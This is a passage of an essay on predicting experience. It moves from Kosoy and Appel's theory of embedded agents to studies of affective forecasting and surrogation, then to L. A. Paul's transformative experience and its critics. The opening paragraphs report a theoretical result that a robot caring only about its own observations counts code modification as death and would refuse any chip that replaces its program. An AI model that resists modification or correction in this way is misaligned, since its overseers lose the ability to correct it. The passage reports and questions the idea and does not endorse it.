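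The two robots are now on an equal footing, because each is a part of the physical world that runs a certain program. If the chip alters only the wheels or the camera, the first robot can work out from the second what would happen to its body and what inputs its program would then receive. A chip that rewrites the program is another matter. The robot finds itself by looking for its present source code, and once the chip is in, that code is no longer running. Kosoy says in the interview that one can view modification as a special case of being destroyed. (Ordinary learning is not a change of this sort, because the program takes its whole past as input.)

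In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the universe running more programs can never make an agent worse off. For an agent that cares only about its own observations, death must therefore be the worst possible outcome. Such a robot would turn down any chip that replaced its code, even if a hundred other robots had the chip and did very well. Kosoy and Appel find the general principle odd, since people can imagine fates worse than death. They list several possible explanations, including that something is wrong with the theory.

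A less selfish robot could treat its upgraded self as a successor and judge it by what it achieves. Kosoy thinks one can study most questions about self-improvement this way without physicalism, using infra-Bayesian agents that can reason about programs. Demski and Garrabrant similarly write that an embedded agent's future self "is not privileged" and is just another part of the environment. On that view, robots that already have the chip are the obvious evidence about what a robot's successor would be like.

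Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform has the properties one would want. For example, a more informative hypothesis never yields less information about which programs are running. The proofs assume finite sets of programs and physical states. Kosoy and Appel have not proved that an agent of this kind learns faster or loses less reward while learning than a Cartesian one.

### Whether an agent needs to predict experience at all

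All four designs deal with actions and inputs. Kosoy and Appel define an agent's "experienced histories" as sequences of observations and actions on which the universe runs the agent's program. None of the four includes a hypothesis about what it is like to receive an input, so none supplies the revisable bridges to experience that Bensinger asked for. If a chip left every input and action the same, all four would predict that nothing had changed. The patient considering an implant also wants to know whether her experience would change, because she might keep playing the same records and saying she enjoys them even though the music no longer moved her.

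Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has argued that an agent does not need bridge hypotheses specific to experience. Most agents observe something, revise their beliefs and then choose. An updateless agent chooses a complete plan at the start, with an output for every possible input, and judges the plan by what would happen in each possible world if its program followed that plan. In the plan "accept the chip if the camera shows that the other robot is doing well", the program uses the picture only to select an output. The agent has to know how the world depends on its program's outputs, but it never has to predict what the picture will look like to it.

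Kosoy and Appel considered and rejected this way of evaluating plans. Suppose somebody runs the first robot's program on a false memory of a hundred successful chip installations. If a plan covers every possible input, the robot is responsible for what its program does in that case too, even though none of the installations happened. But an agent can't learn from its past unless it can trust its memory, so Kosoy and Appel hold it responsible for its program's output only when the universe really ran the program at each earlier stage of the remembered history. They call this definition tentative. To apply it, the agent has to work out which inputs its program receives in a given physical world, so it needs a rule for getting from physics to inputs, even if it doesn't need one for feelings.

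An agent again needs beliefs linking physical states to feelings when it ranks possible worlds, if its preferences depend on what it feels. A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels can rank worlds by counting parcels, but the patient ranks them partly by how much pain she is in. To compare a world in which she has the implant with one in which she doesn't, she needs a belief about which states of her altered brain would hurt.

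## A stranger's report against one's own imagination: the speed-dating experiment

Few patients could say which states of their altered brains would hurt. But a patient doesn't need to know this if she asks someone who already has the implant how he feels, and expects to feel the same. Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, calls this surrogation, and the person who gives the report is the surrogate. Surrogation requires the similarity assumption but no theory of the brain. Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson tested it in a speed-dating experiment, reported in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009).

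### One woman's rating of one man

In the first experiment, as Time (2009) and National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describe it, 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted, on a scale from 1 to 100, how much she would enjoy the date. Some based their predictions on the man's photograph and a short profile, which gave his age, height, home town and favourite film, food, song and so on. The others saw only the rating another woman had given her own date with the same man. After each prediction, the experimenters showed the woman the other kind of information too, so that all the women had the same kinds of information when they met their dates. Afterwards, each woman rated her date on the same scale.

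The error, meaning the gap between a woman's forecast and her later rating, was 49% smaller among the women who predicted from a stranger's rating than among those who predicted from the man's profile. A woman who simply copies a stranger's rating is wrong by however much their two ratings differ. So if the women more or less copied the stranger's rating, two women who had met the same man differed in their ratings by only about half as much as a woman's forecast from his profile differed from her own later rating.

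Most of the women didn't believe this. Seventy-five percent thought the profile would have given them a better forecast of the date they had just been on, and 84% thought it would for a future date with a different man.

In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, expecting another student to read it and classify the writer's personality as type A (good), B (neutral) or C (bad). Half of them read descriptions of the three types and predicted how they would feel about each verdict. Before predicting, the other half read only a report of how one earlier student had felt about being classified as type C. Everyone then received a C. The prediction error was 63% smaller for the students who had read the report. A separate group of 63 students, who only heard about the experiment, expected by a wide margin that the descriptions would be more useful.

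Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) used these figures to advise people choosing a cruise that they would be "30 to 60 percent more likely" to predict their experience accurately if they asked a returning passenger. Gilbert and his colleagues found that the errors were smaller, which is not quite the same as more people predicting accurately.

It is also possible that the women with profiles imagined well from poor material. The stranger had spent five minutes with the man, and a photograph can't show whether he is easy to talk to. (A National Geographic article discusses whether the men lied on their profiles. Gilbert thought this unlikely, since flattering lies should have made the women expect too much, and they expected too little.) Whether the imagination or the material was at fault matters less to someone who has to make a choice, because she will seldom have anything better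 than a profile.

Because they expected too little, a rating may have helped just by hinting that these dates were more fun than they sounded. Any woman's rating of any of the eight men would have given that hint. A third group, given ratings of a different man, would have shown how much of the improvement came from women's agreement about the man himself.

The stranger's rating may also have affected how much the women enjoyed their dates. Every woman saw it before her date, so both groups were exposed to the same influence, but that doesn't remove it. If a woman enjoys a date more because she has read that someone else did, her enjoyment moves towards the stranger's rating, which then becomes a better forecast than it would otherwise have been. This would favour the group that had the rating when making their forecasts. Glowing reports of an implant may likewise improve a patient's experience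 of it, though she probably wouldn't mind that effect.

### How people misimagine their own feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. The best-known error in such forecasts is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long one will react to an event. In one experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, 42 people forecast how happy they would be if someone accepted an offer they had made. Their forecasts averaged 7.05, and the feelings they later reported averaged 6.35, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

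*Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) identifies focalism as one cause of forecasting errors. People think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Others, who knew that they would get a prize and do a task, predicted how they would feel at the end. Those who knew what the prize was predicted badly, arguably because they pictured the prize and not the tedium. Those who knew only how one earlier participant had felt predicted well. Focalism can distort forecasts about other people too. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* describes a study in which students from the Midwest expected Californians to be much happier because of the weather, although the two groups reported the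 same wellbeing.

People also predict their future feelings from how they feel now. Wilson and Gilbert report that shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and that addicts who have just injected heroin underestimate how much they will crave it when they have none. This error goes in the opposite direction from the impact bias. A patient in severe pain who imagines life without pain may make a similar mistake.

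The third error is forgetting that one will adapt. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people who imagine blindness tend to imagine the shock of becoming blind, when they ought to imagine living with blindness for decades. Wilson and Gilbert think that people recover faster than they expect because they fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened. In predictions about illness, neglecting adaptation may matter more than focalism. Walsh and Ayton describe experiments by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson in which exercises that drew people's attention to adaptation reduced the bias, while exercises meant to correct focalism by broadening their attention had little effect.

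A surrogate doesn't have to imagine any of this. He is living with the condition alongside the rest of his life, and he has adapted to it as much as he will for now. But he should report what he feels at the moment, because people misremember their feelings and tend to recall unusual occasions. Gilbert therefore recommends asking someone whose experience is recent.

*Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* calls the impact bias robust but mentions problems with the methods of some studies. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the bias comes from the wording of the questions. People forecast how they will feel *about* an event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general, when most of them are thinking about something else. This criticism doesn't apply to the speed-dating result, because the women rated the date both times. The result also isn't an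 example of the impact bias, because the women enjoyed the date more than they had expected.

### Why people prefer to imagine

Gilbert attributes the resistance to people's belief that they are unlike others. Most people believe that they drive better than average and are less likely to get lung cancer, so they may well also believe that other people's feelings are a poor guide to their own. Gilbert himself told Time that his first wife couldn't have predicted what his second wife's marriage to him would be like, because he had changed. He then added, laughing, that he was almost certainly falling for the bias he studied.

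People seem more inclined to think they differ from others when they reason from others to themselves than when they reason from themselves to others. *Consumers* (2010) summarises work by Caglar Irmak, Beth Vallen and Sankar Sen that distinguishes between asking "Will others like it?" and asking "If others like it, do I?" People answer the first question by starting from their own tastes. The second makes them think about other people's tastes and then decide whether they share them, and they are less ready to agree. In the case of the hallucinogen, they would accept an inference from Rob's experience to other people's but resist one from other people's experience to Rob's, although both depend on people being alike.

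Gilbert and Wilson's group later tested whether making too little use of a peer's opinion was a Western habit. Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Just Because You Like It Doesn't Mean I Will Too*, told European American and Korean participants what was in an unusual combination of foods, how much one peer liked it, or both. The National Science Foundation's summary of the research reports that the Koreans also underused the peer's opinion.

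Merely having an opinion may be enough to make people use others' opinions less well. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had people estimate how many calories foods contain. Some could form their own estimate before seeing other people's, and some could not. The paper's theory is that people do better if they suspend their own judgment. Nobody has special insight into calories, so a belief in one's own uniqueness can't be the whole explanation for why people make poor use of others' opinions.

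### Ten patients, a thousand patients and an invented disease

No woman in the speed-dating experiment had both kinds of information when she made her forecast, though people in ordinary life usually do. A patient can hardly learn how happy the recipients of an implant are without learning that it is an implant, and then she will start to imagine having one.

Walsh and Ayton therefore tested how people use both kinds of information. In their first study, 591 people, nearly all students, imagined a doctor telling them that they had a medical condition, and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be after living with it for a year. Some read about kidney failure and dialysis, some learned that ten patients had rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, and some received both.

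| What the respondents saw | Predicted happiness | Distance from the patients' 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 3.83 | 2.67 |
| Description and rating | 4.36 | 2.14 |
| Rating only | 5.69 | 0.81 |

Adding the rating to the description closed only a fifth of the gap. Even people who had only the rating made predictions below it.

The respondents rated their own current happiness at 6.8, so they may have found it hard to believe that people on dialysis were almost as happy. They may also have had lurid ideas about kidney disease. Walsh and Ayton dealt with the second possibility by inventing a disease, piciloma, and telling people that surrogates who had it reported an average happiness of 3, 5 or 7. Each extra point in this rating raised the average forecast by about 0.48 points without a description of the disease's headaches and shivers, but by only 0.21 with one. People expected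 to be happier than the surrogates when the surrogates' rating was low, and less happy than them when it was high. Raising the number of surrogates from ten to a thousand barely changed the figure without a description, from 0.48 to 0.49. A scale with more room at the ends did not remove the effect either.

Some discounting is reasonable. A person who knows something relevant about herself should let it count, as the volunteer did when he weighed 25 users against his own guess. But these people knew nothing about the disease, and they discounted a thousand sufferers as heavily as ten. Variation between sufferers should make a person less sure of her forecast, but it doesn't justify this discounting. She should still centre her forecast on the average unless she has reason to think she would do better or worse than the average sufferer.

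People's belief that they are different from others explains less of this than one might expect. In another study, respondents learned that patients had rated their own happiness at 2.5, then predicted happiness ratings for themselves and for someone close to them, such as a partner. With only the patients' rating to go on, they predicted 3.20 for themselves and 3.17 for the other person, so any belief that they were exceptions extended to that person too.

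Walsh and Ayton acknowledge that they could judge the forecasts' accuracy only indirectly, which weakens the case for calling them errors. None of the respondents went on to develop kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton used the patients' 6.5 as the best estimate of how happy the respondents would have been. This again relies on the similarity assumption, here applied to ten patients and a group of respondents with an average age of 21. The speed-dating experiment provides better evidence because each woman found out how she felt.

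### Choosing whom to ask

Gilbert argues that people agree about most sources of pleasure and pain. For example, they prefer being warm to being cold and winning to losing. He accepts that surrogation works badly where people's responses vary widely, as they do with music.

In Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky's *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (2011), participants in four studies chose music using other people's recommendations. They were strongly drawn to advisers whose past choices resembled their own. The more sharply people discriminated between pieces, the more they looked for a similar adviser rather than going with the majority. This makes sense, because someone who likes nearly every song about equally loses little by taking bad advice.

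Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that a stranger can be as good a surrogate as a friend, although people expect the friend to be better. In 2009, Gilbert and colleagues, from the same group, had suggested that friends would be better because people befriend those who share their preferences. But two friends may be alike in many ways and still disagree about the thing in question.

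Another approach is to ask a lot of people and take the average. Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste*, show that this can improve forecasts of what one person will enjoy, as it does for matters of fact. How much it helps depends on how sharply people discriminate, how diverse the crowd is and how similar its tastes are to one's own. A simple case shows why. Suppose that any two people's ratings have a correlation of $r$. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average ratings of $n$ others is then

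$$\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

If $r$ is 0.3, one stranger's ratings correlate with one's own at 0.30, and the average of ten strangers' ratings correlates at 0.49. Averaging more strangers cannot raise the correlation above $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, because the average reflects only the taste that people have in common. A single adviser whose ratings correlated with one's own at 0.6 would predict them better than the average of everyone else's ratings.

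The trouble is finding that adviser. Pantelis Analytis, Daniel Barkoczi and Stefan Herzog examined this in *Social Learning Strategies for Matters of Taste* (2018), using simulations based on a large set of people's ratings of jokes. They took strategies from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or books, and treated them as things a person could do. Suppose three strangers have rated a new joke 8, 4 and 3, and their past ratings correlate with one's own at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are at least three ways to forecast one's own rating:

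- Averaging everyone gives 5.
- Copying the most similar person gives 8.
- Weighting each person by similarity gives $(0.6\times8+0.3\times4+0.1\times3)/(0.6+0.3+0.1)=6.3$.

Analytis and his colleagues found that the best strategy depends on how many jokes one has already rated. Experienced people do well by relying mostly on those who seem similar to them. Inexperienced people can't estimate similarity reliably, so they do better by picking what most people like, even though tastes differ.

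The reason is that a correlation based on only a few ratings can be large by chance. If two people have rated only two jokes in common, the correlation between their ratings is always exactly 1 or −1, unless one of them rated both jokes the same. If someone picks the most similar of 50 strangers whose tastes are unrelated to their own, the best match will typically show a correlation of about 0.92 after five jokes in common and about 0.31 after 50, by luck alone (assuming that the ratings follow bell curves). A correlation of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of similarity after five jokes, but after 50 it is probably a sign of real similarity.

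The number of jokes at which a person should switch depends on how much other people vary in their similarity to her and on how mainstream her tastes are. Someone with odd tastes gets less from the average and has more to gain from finding others like her. But before she has rated any jokes, she can't tell that her tastes are odd. Feeling unusual is poor evidence, because most people feel that way.

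Someone with no experience at all has no ratings to compare with anyone's, so she can't tell which strangers are most like her and should average their ratings. The patient considering an implant has no experience of implants, but if she has taken painkillers that some of the recipients also took, she could give more weight to the recipients who responded to them as she did. This helps only if people who respond alike to painkillers also respond alike to implants, which she can check in the records of recipients who have had both. If pairs of recipients who responded alike to the painkillers felt no more alike after surgery than other pairs, she should use the plain average.

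All these experiments except the ones about illness concern ordinary experiences that leave people much as they were. A woman rates a five-minute date with the same brain, and presumably the same idea of a good time, that she had when she made her forecast. Someone who has lived with dialysis for years may mean something different by a rating of 6.5 than a healthy student does, and Walsh and Ayton mention that people can reinterpret a scale after going through an event. An implant would go further, since it would act on the brain that produces the rating. The philosopher L. A. Paul objects that some experiences also change what a person cares about, in which case even an accurate forecast of her later happiness might not settle whether she should want the experience now.

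## Becoming a parent or gaining a sense: choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she fundamentally cares about. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, illustrates this with an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted recommend it warmly, but they add that only a vampire can understand what is good about it, and the bite may have changed what they want. Paul thinks that having a child, joining the military or emigrating can be transformative in the same way. Her 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, adds the example of cochlear implants, which allow some deaf people to hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out, many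 people can decide whether to gain a sense through surgery, for themselves or for someone else.

### Why Paul thinks the usual method fails

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers a couple who could afford a child and are wondering whether to have one. They imagine their life as parents, compare it with life without children, and choose whichever seems better. Paul argues that they cannot choose rationally in this way. Her argument has three premises:

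1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give each important outcome at least an approximate value.
2. If she chooses by what her life would be like, the value of an outcome to her depends on what it would be like to live through it.
3. She cannot know what a radically new kind of experience is like until she has had it.

The chooser therefore cannot assign a value to the new experience beforehand. Nora, for example, has been deaf from birth and is considering a cochlear implant. She can look up the risks of the operation and how many words recipients learn to recognise. But she cannot base her decision on what hearing would be like, because she does not know what it is like.

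By the same argument, a couple who stay childless because they imagine they would hate being parents are reasoning no better than a couple who have a child because they imagine they would love it. Paul does not think either choice is wrong, and she allows that people can make it rationally on other grounds, as when farmers had children because they needed more workers. But she thinks the experience of parenthood could be so good or so bad that nothing else would matter much.

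Decision theorists have rules for people who know very little. Under maximin, one picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under maximax, the option whose best outcome is best. A cautious diner in a Midwestern restaurant uses maximin when she orders the steak rather than an unusual seafood dish. She needs to know how unpleasant rubbery seafood would be, which she can judge from past meals, but not how likely it is. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it can't apply the rule this way. Listing "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as the possible outcomes doesn't help her, Paul argues, because she doesn't know how intense either experience would be.

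Changes in what a person cares about raise a separate difficulty. Suppose Nora learns that if she gained hearing, she would come to love music and care less about the company of her deaf friends. Even if she knew exactly what hearing was like, she would still have to decide whether to judge that life by her current preferences or by those she would have afterwards.

### Mary's first sight of red

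Paul's third premise relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn for the first time what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

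David Lewis rejected that conclusion in *What Experience Teaches*. He agreed that no lesson could have taught Mary what red is like, but he denied that she learns a new fact when she sees it. He thought she instead gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. For Lewis, knowing what an experience is like is a kind of know-how, and people often can't acquire know-how from a lecture.

Paul takes no side, since on either view Mary was missing something before she left the room. But the difference matters for forecasting. If Lewis is right, Nora lacks the ability to imagine hearing, so she cannot use imagination to predict it. She might still know every fact about what hearing would do to her, including whether she would enjoy it.

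Paul would answer that Mary can't know even this. Red might delight her or terrify her, and she can't tell which. In a footnote, though, Paul accepts that Jackson's Mary might be able to work out which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause, because she knows all of science. Paul sets this possibility aside because real people have no such science. That is reasonable when deciding what prospective parents should do today, but it means part of their difficulty comes from the present state of science, which can improve.

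### Lucky parents and the choice of a reference class

Instead of trying to imagine parenthood, people could ask parents about it. Paul replies that parents can't convey what it is like, any more than an Australian can convey the taste of Vegemite. They might still be able to say how good it is. Paul considers this possibility by dividing parents into the lucky, who are better off than they would have been without children, and the unlucky, who are worse off. If the lucky greatly outnumbered the unlucky, it might seem rational to have a child for that reason alone.

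The surveys she reviews offer little support for this. By many measures, parents with children at home are less satisfied with life on average than other people, although one study found that fathers are more satisfied. Surveys also can't count the lucky parents directly, because nobody can observe how the same parent would have fared without the child (Holland's fundamental problem again).

Paul's main objection would remain even if the surveys were clear. She imagines Sally, who has always expected a child to make her happy but stays childless purely because of the survey averages. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally's own feelings play no part in her decision. If Sally trusts her feeling that she would be one of the parents made happy by a child, Paul sees no rational basis for her confidence. The surveys describe how outcomes vary across parents but not where Sally would fall.

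Paul allows that Sally could choose rationally in one case, if a perfect physical duplicate of her had a child and told her what value to give the experience. Sally still wouldn't know what being a parent was like. Paul dismisses the case as science fiction, but it suggests that other people's reports fall short because those people aren't similar enough to Sally, and similarity is a matter of degree.

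It also comes in different respects. A reference class is a group of people whose outcomes one takes as evidence about oneself, and everyone belongs to many. The Victorian logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. Should John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, go to Madeira?

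Nora might face the same problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers have recorded how cochlear implants changed people's satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. Among 40 recipients who had been deaf from birth, satisfaction fell by 1 point on average. Among 60 recipients who spent most of their time with hearing people, it rose by 1 point. Nora fits both descriptions, as do 10 of the recipients. The two averages don't settle how those 10 fared:

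| Recipients | Number | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf from birth, mostly hearing company (like Nora) | 10 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Deaf from birth, mostly deaf company | 30 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Deaf since later in life, mostly hearing company | 50 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Average for all who were deaf from birth | 40 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average for all in mostly hearing company | 60 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

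Both possibilities produce the same two averages, but people like Nora do well under A and badly under B, so she should ask about those 10 recipients directly. If they gained 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between individuals, the standard error of that average is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95. Given both this error and the variation between people, Nora has roughly a one in four chance of being less satisfied than before.

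She could narrow the class further, to recipients who share her age, job and temperament. Each restriction makes the remaining people more like her but leaves fewer of them. If she keeps going, she will be the only member left, and she has no outcome to report yet. How far she should narrow the class depends on which characteristics affect the outcome, and she can learn that only from other recipients.

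### When the treatment changes the person who answers

Nora might still wonder what a rise of 2 points means if the implant changes what satisfies people. Paul and Healy (2018) address this problem in *Transformative Treatments* by imagining psychologists who randomly choose half of a group of undergraduates and have a vampire bite them. Few of the students wanted to be vampires beforehand. Afterwards, all the bitten students are delighted and none wants to go back, while the others feel as they did before. The psychologists would be wrong to conclude that the students had wanted to be vampires all along without realising it, because the bite replaced their preferences with a vampire's.

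The same doubt arises over economics courses. Researchers have asked for decades whether studying economics makes people more selfish. Suppose an experiment randomly assigned students to an introductory course and found that it does. The course might have replaced their values, or it might have helped them express values they already had. Both explanations predict the same difference between the groups. The experimenters could test everyone's selfishness beforehand and randomise separately among the selfish and the generous, but this would show only whom the course affects most. Asking the students wouldn't settle it either. They may say the course opened their eyes because it indoctrinated them, or say it changed them because they are embarrassed about their earlier opinions.

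Paul and Healy argue that if a treatment replaces people's core preferences, the untreated group no longer works as a control, because the treated group has in effect become a new population. They compare this to an experiment in which an assistant pushes the subjects out of a side door and replaces them with other people.

This overstates the problem. Because assignment was random, the unbitten students still show what the bitten students would have said without the bite, so the experiment still measures the bite's effect on what people say. But we can no longer be sure that the effect is a benefit. When aspirin lowers a person's pain rating from 6 to 3, she gives both ratings by much the same standard, whereas when a bite raises her satisfaction rating from 6 to 9, she gives the first rating by a human's standard and the second by a vampire's.

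Nora could therefore learn from a trial of cochlear implants how satisfied she would probably say she was after getting one. She would need a different study to learn whether she would be better off by her present standards. For example, researchers could ask people like Nora, before their own operations, to rate descriptions of the lives that earlier recipients went on to lead.

### Knowing how good without knowing what it is like

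Several of Paul's critics argue that a person can judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, where customers have an experience that almost nobody has had before. Thousands of people have tried it, all of them valued it greatly, and entry is free. Someone who has never been inside has no idea what it is like but has excellent reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know that they should not accept torture for a couple of dollars.

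Besides testimony, Dougherty and colleagues point to behaviour and similar experiences as evidence. We can see that a dog bounding along a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Someone revolted by soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies can expect to dislike Vegemite, and a kindergarten teacher who loves being around children has some reason to think he would enjoy having his own.

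They also argue that Paul's reasoning would rule out rational decisions in too many cases, because almost any choice carries some chance of a new experience. Accepting a first date, for example, might one day lead to parenthood, so by that reasoning a person who couldn't put a value on parenthood couldn't rationally decide whether to go.

The Mystery Closet is a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody can know the value of an experience before having it. It is less helpful in Nora's case, because she gets opposite answers from two reference classes. Everyone who has been in the closet liked it, so a newcomer gets the same answer whichever class she picks.

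Dougherty and colleagues accept that conflicting evidence makes such choices hard, but they deny that the novelty of the experience does. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how confident one should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

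Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, proposes a way to predict a new experience using evidence about people like oneself. What an experience is like for someone depends on the physical facts about it and on what that person is like, so there should be principles linking both to whether she will find it good or bad. Supertasters, who are unusually sensitive to flavour, tend to dislike strong foods, so a supertaster can predict that she won't enjoy Vegemite without knowing how it tastes. Likewise, depression in a parent is associated with behavioural problems in children, and parents of children with these problems report more stress. A depressed person therefore has some reason to expect parenthood to go badly.

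Sharadin thinks that such principles can also predict how an experience will change a person. Adopting a puppy may make a selfish man less selfish, but it won't make him a saint. If Sharadin is right, Nora can ask how the implant changed the values of people who had values like hers beforehand.

He claims that she needs to know only whether the experience will be good or bad, not how good or bad. That would be enough if she could be certain which it was. But suppose there is a 70% chance that she would find hearing slightly pleasant, worth 1 point, and a 30% chance that she would find it dreadful, worth −10. Hearing would probably be good for her, but its expected value is $0.7 - 3 = -2.3$. She therefore needs at least a rough idea of how good or bad it would be, which Paul thought she couldn't have. Other recipients can provide one by saying what they would give up to keep the device or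 get rid of it.

### Treating one's own preferences as unknown facts

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to fit a person's uncertainty about her own values into standard decision theory. Ordinarily, a person is unsure what the world is like but knows how much she would value each outcome. Pettigrew treats her values as another fact about the world that she is unsure of.

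In his example, someone who has never tried Vegemite can bet on a coin. If it lands heads, he wins a slice of toast and Vegemite, and if it lands tails, he loses £1. Suppose for illustration that he would either like the toast as much as winning £2 or dislike it as much as losing £3. If $p$ is the probability that he would like it, his expected gain from a fair coin, in pounds, is

$$\tfrac12\big[2p-3(1-p)\big]-\tfrac12 = \tfrac12(5p-4).$$

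He should take the bet if $p$ is above 0.8. He can estimate $p$ from other people's reactions, without knowing what Vegemite tastes like.

A drawback of the method is that anyone who follows it has to treat a familiar gamble and an unfamiliar one alike if the probabilities and values are the same. A cautious person might prefer the familiar gamble, and that preference isn't obviously irrational.

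Paul herself objects that such a choice would be inauthentic. She thinks people should make important decisions from their own point of view, and that someone who relies on statistics about others is like someone who obeys a moral code he doesn't believe in. Pettigrew answers that he consults other people to find out about himself. If a survey found that 70% of people in some population put a high value on being a parent, he might reasonably conclude that there is a 70% chance he would too. But if he learned that these people disagreed with him about everything else, he would stop relying on the survey, whereas someone who was merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to stop.

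This seems a good answer, because Sally reads the surveys to find out what she would feel, and so doesn't have to ignore her feelings when she reads them. Pettigrew has since returned to Paul's objection in a separate paper, where he calls it the Authenticity Reply.

Uncertainty about one's future preferences is easier to handle than a change in them. Pettigrew suggests that a person could score each possible life by a weighted average of the values she holds at different times in that life. Suppose someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. By his present values, adopting is worth 4 and not adopting is worth 6. If he adopts, he will come to value family more, and he will then put the value of having adopted at 9. If he doesn't adopt, his values won't change. Giving his later values a weight of $w$ and his present ones a weight of $1-w$, he gets

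$$\text{adopt: } 4(1-w)+9w = 4+5w, \qquad \text{don't adopt: } 6.$$

He should adopt if $w$ is above 0.4. This threshold depends on the assumption that a 9 on his later scale means the same as a 9 on his present one, which Paul and Healy questioned with their vampire example.

Pettigrew doesn't claim to know what $w$ should be. If people give little weight to future selves who differ from them, they will rarely choose to change, even for the better. If they give those selves a lot of weight, they may have to act on values they now reject. In a passage from Paul's book that Dougherty and colleagues quote, a vegetarian Buddhist who was bitten by a vampire against her will now loves being a vampire. With a high enough $w$, she ought to have volunteered. She might have learned what she would come to value by studying other vampires beforehand, but not how much those values should count before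 she had them.

### Building up an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones

The philosopher Amy Kind argues that people can often imagine an experience they have never had by combining and adjusting experiences they have had, which she calls imaginative scaffolding. For example, someone who has never been a parent may have gone weeks without proper sleep, nursed a sick relative and fallen in love. With enough skill, they might use these experiences to form a fair idea of parenthood. *Making transformative decisions*, a thesis from the University of St Andrews, counts this among the more promising replies to Paul but rejects it.

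How well scaffolding works presumably depends on which experiences a person already has. A man who lost his hearing at twenty could start from remembered sounds and try to imagine how an implant would distort them. Nora has felt vibrations and seen rhythm, but she has no remembered sounds to start from. Paul similarly points out that being told Vegemite tastes like Marmite helps only if one has tasted Marmite.

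A person also can't tell by imagining harder whether she has the right experience. Like the volunteer in the drug trial, she could ask how accurate similar people's expectations were. Paul and a collaborator, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, according to the John Templeton Foundation. They want to see whether new parents, however well they prepared, feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned otherwise. If the surveys also recorded what people expected to feel, the results could show how much weight prospective parents should give to their own imagination.

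Sharadin adds that imagining a new experience reveals a person's present attitude toward it, even when she predicts the experience poorly, and that this attitude may affect how the experience goes for her.

In the *Précis*, Paul proposes instead that people choose or refuse a transformative experience according to whether they want to discover who they would become. Nora can consult her present preferences about this, since she knows whether she is curious. But she could be very curious about hearing and still want to know how many recipients regret it.

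### Consent to a treatment that may change one's outlook

This problem arises in practice when doctors ask patients to consent to psychedelic treatment. A patient is supposed to understand what she is agreeing to, but she can't know beforehand what the drug is like, and it may permanently change her outlook. In *Ethics and Ego Dissolution* (2021), William Smith and Dominic Sisti argue that psilocybin therefore calls for a fuller consent process than other psychiatric drugs, including discussion of possible changes in personality and worldview.

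Villiger's *Transformative Experience* surveys the debate Paul started and its implications for decision theory and other fields. In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (2024), he argues that patients often know enough to consent to psychedelic therapy even if they can't anticipate the experience, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the therapy offers an effective way to do so.

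This is convincing for a patient with severe depression, who can judge relief from it by her current preferences. It is less convincing for changes unrelated to her illness, such as a new religious belief. It also wouldn't help Nora if she is content with her life as a deaf person, because she would have no bad condition to escape.

Warning patients about such changes may also make the changes more likely. *The Role of Expectations in Transformative Experiences* (2022) argues that expectations matter even when they are unreliable, because they can systematically influence the outcome. A doctor who tells a patient that many people come out of the treatment with a new sense of meaning gives her information she needs, and may also help bring about that change in her.

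## New colours, depth and geometric patterns: predictions from the physiology of vision

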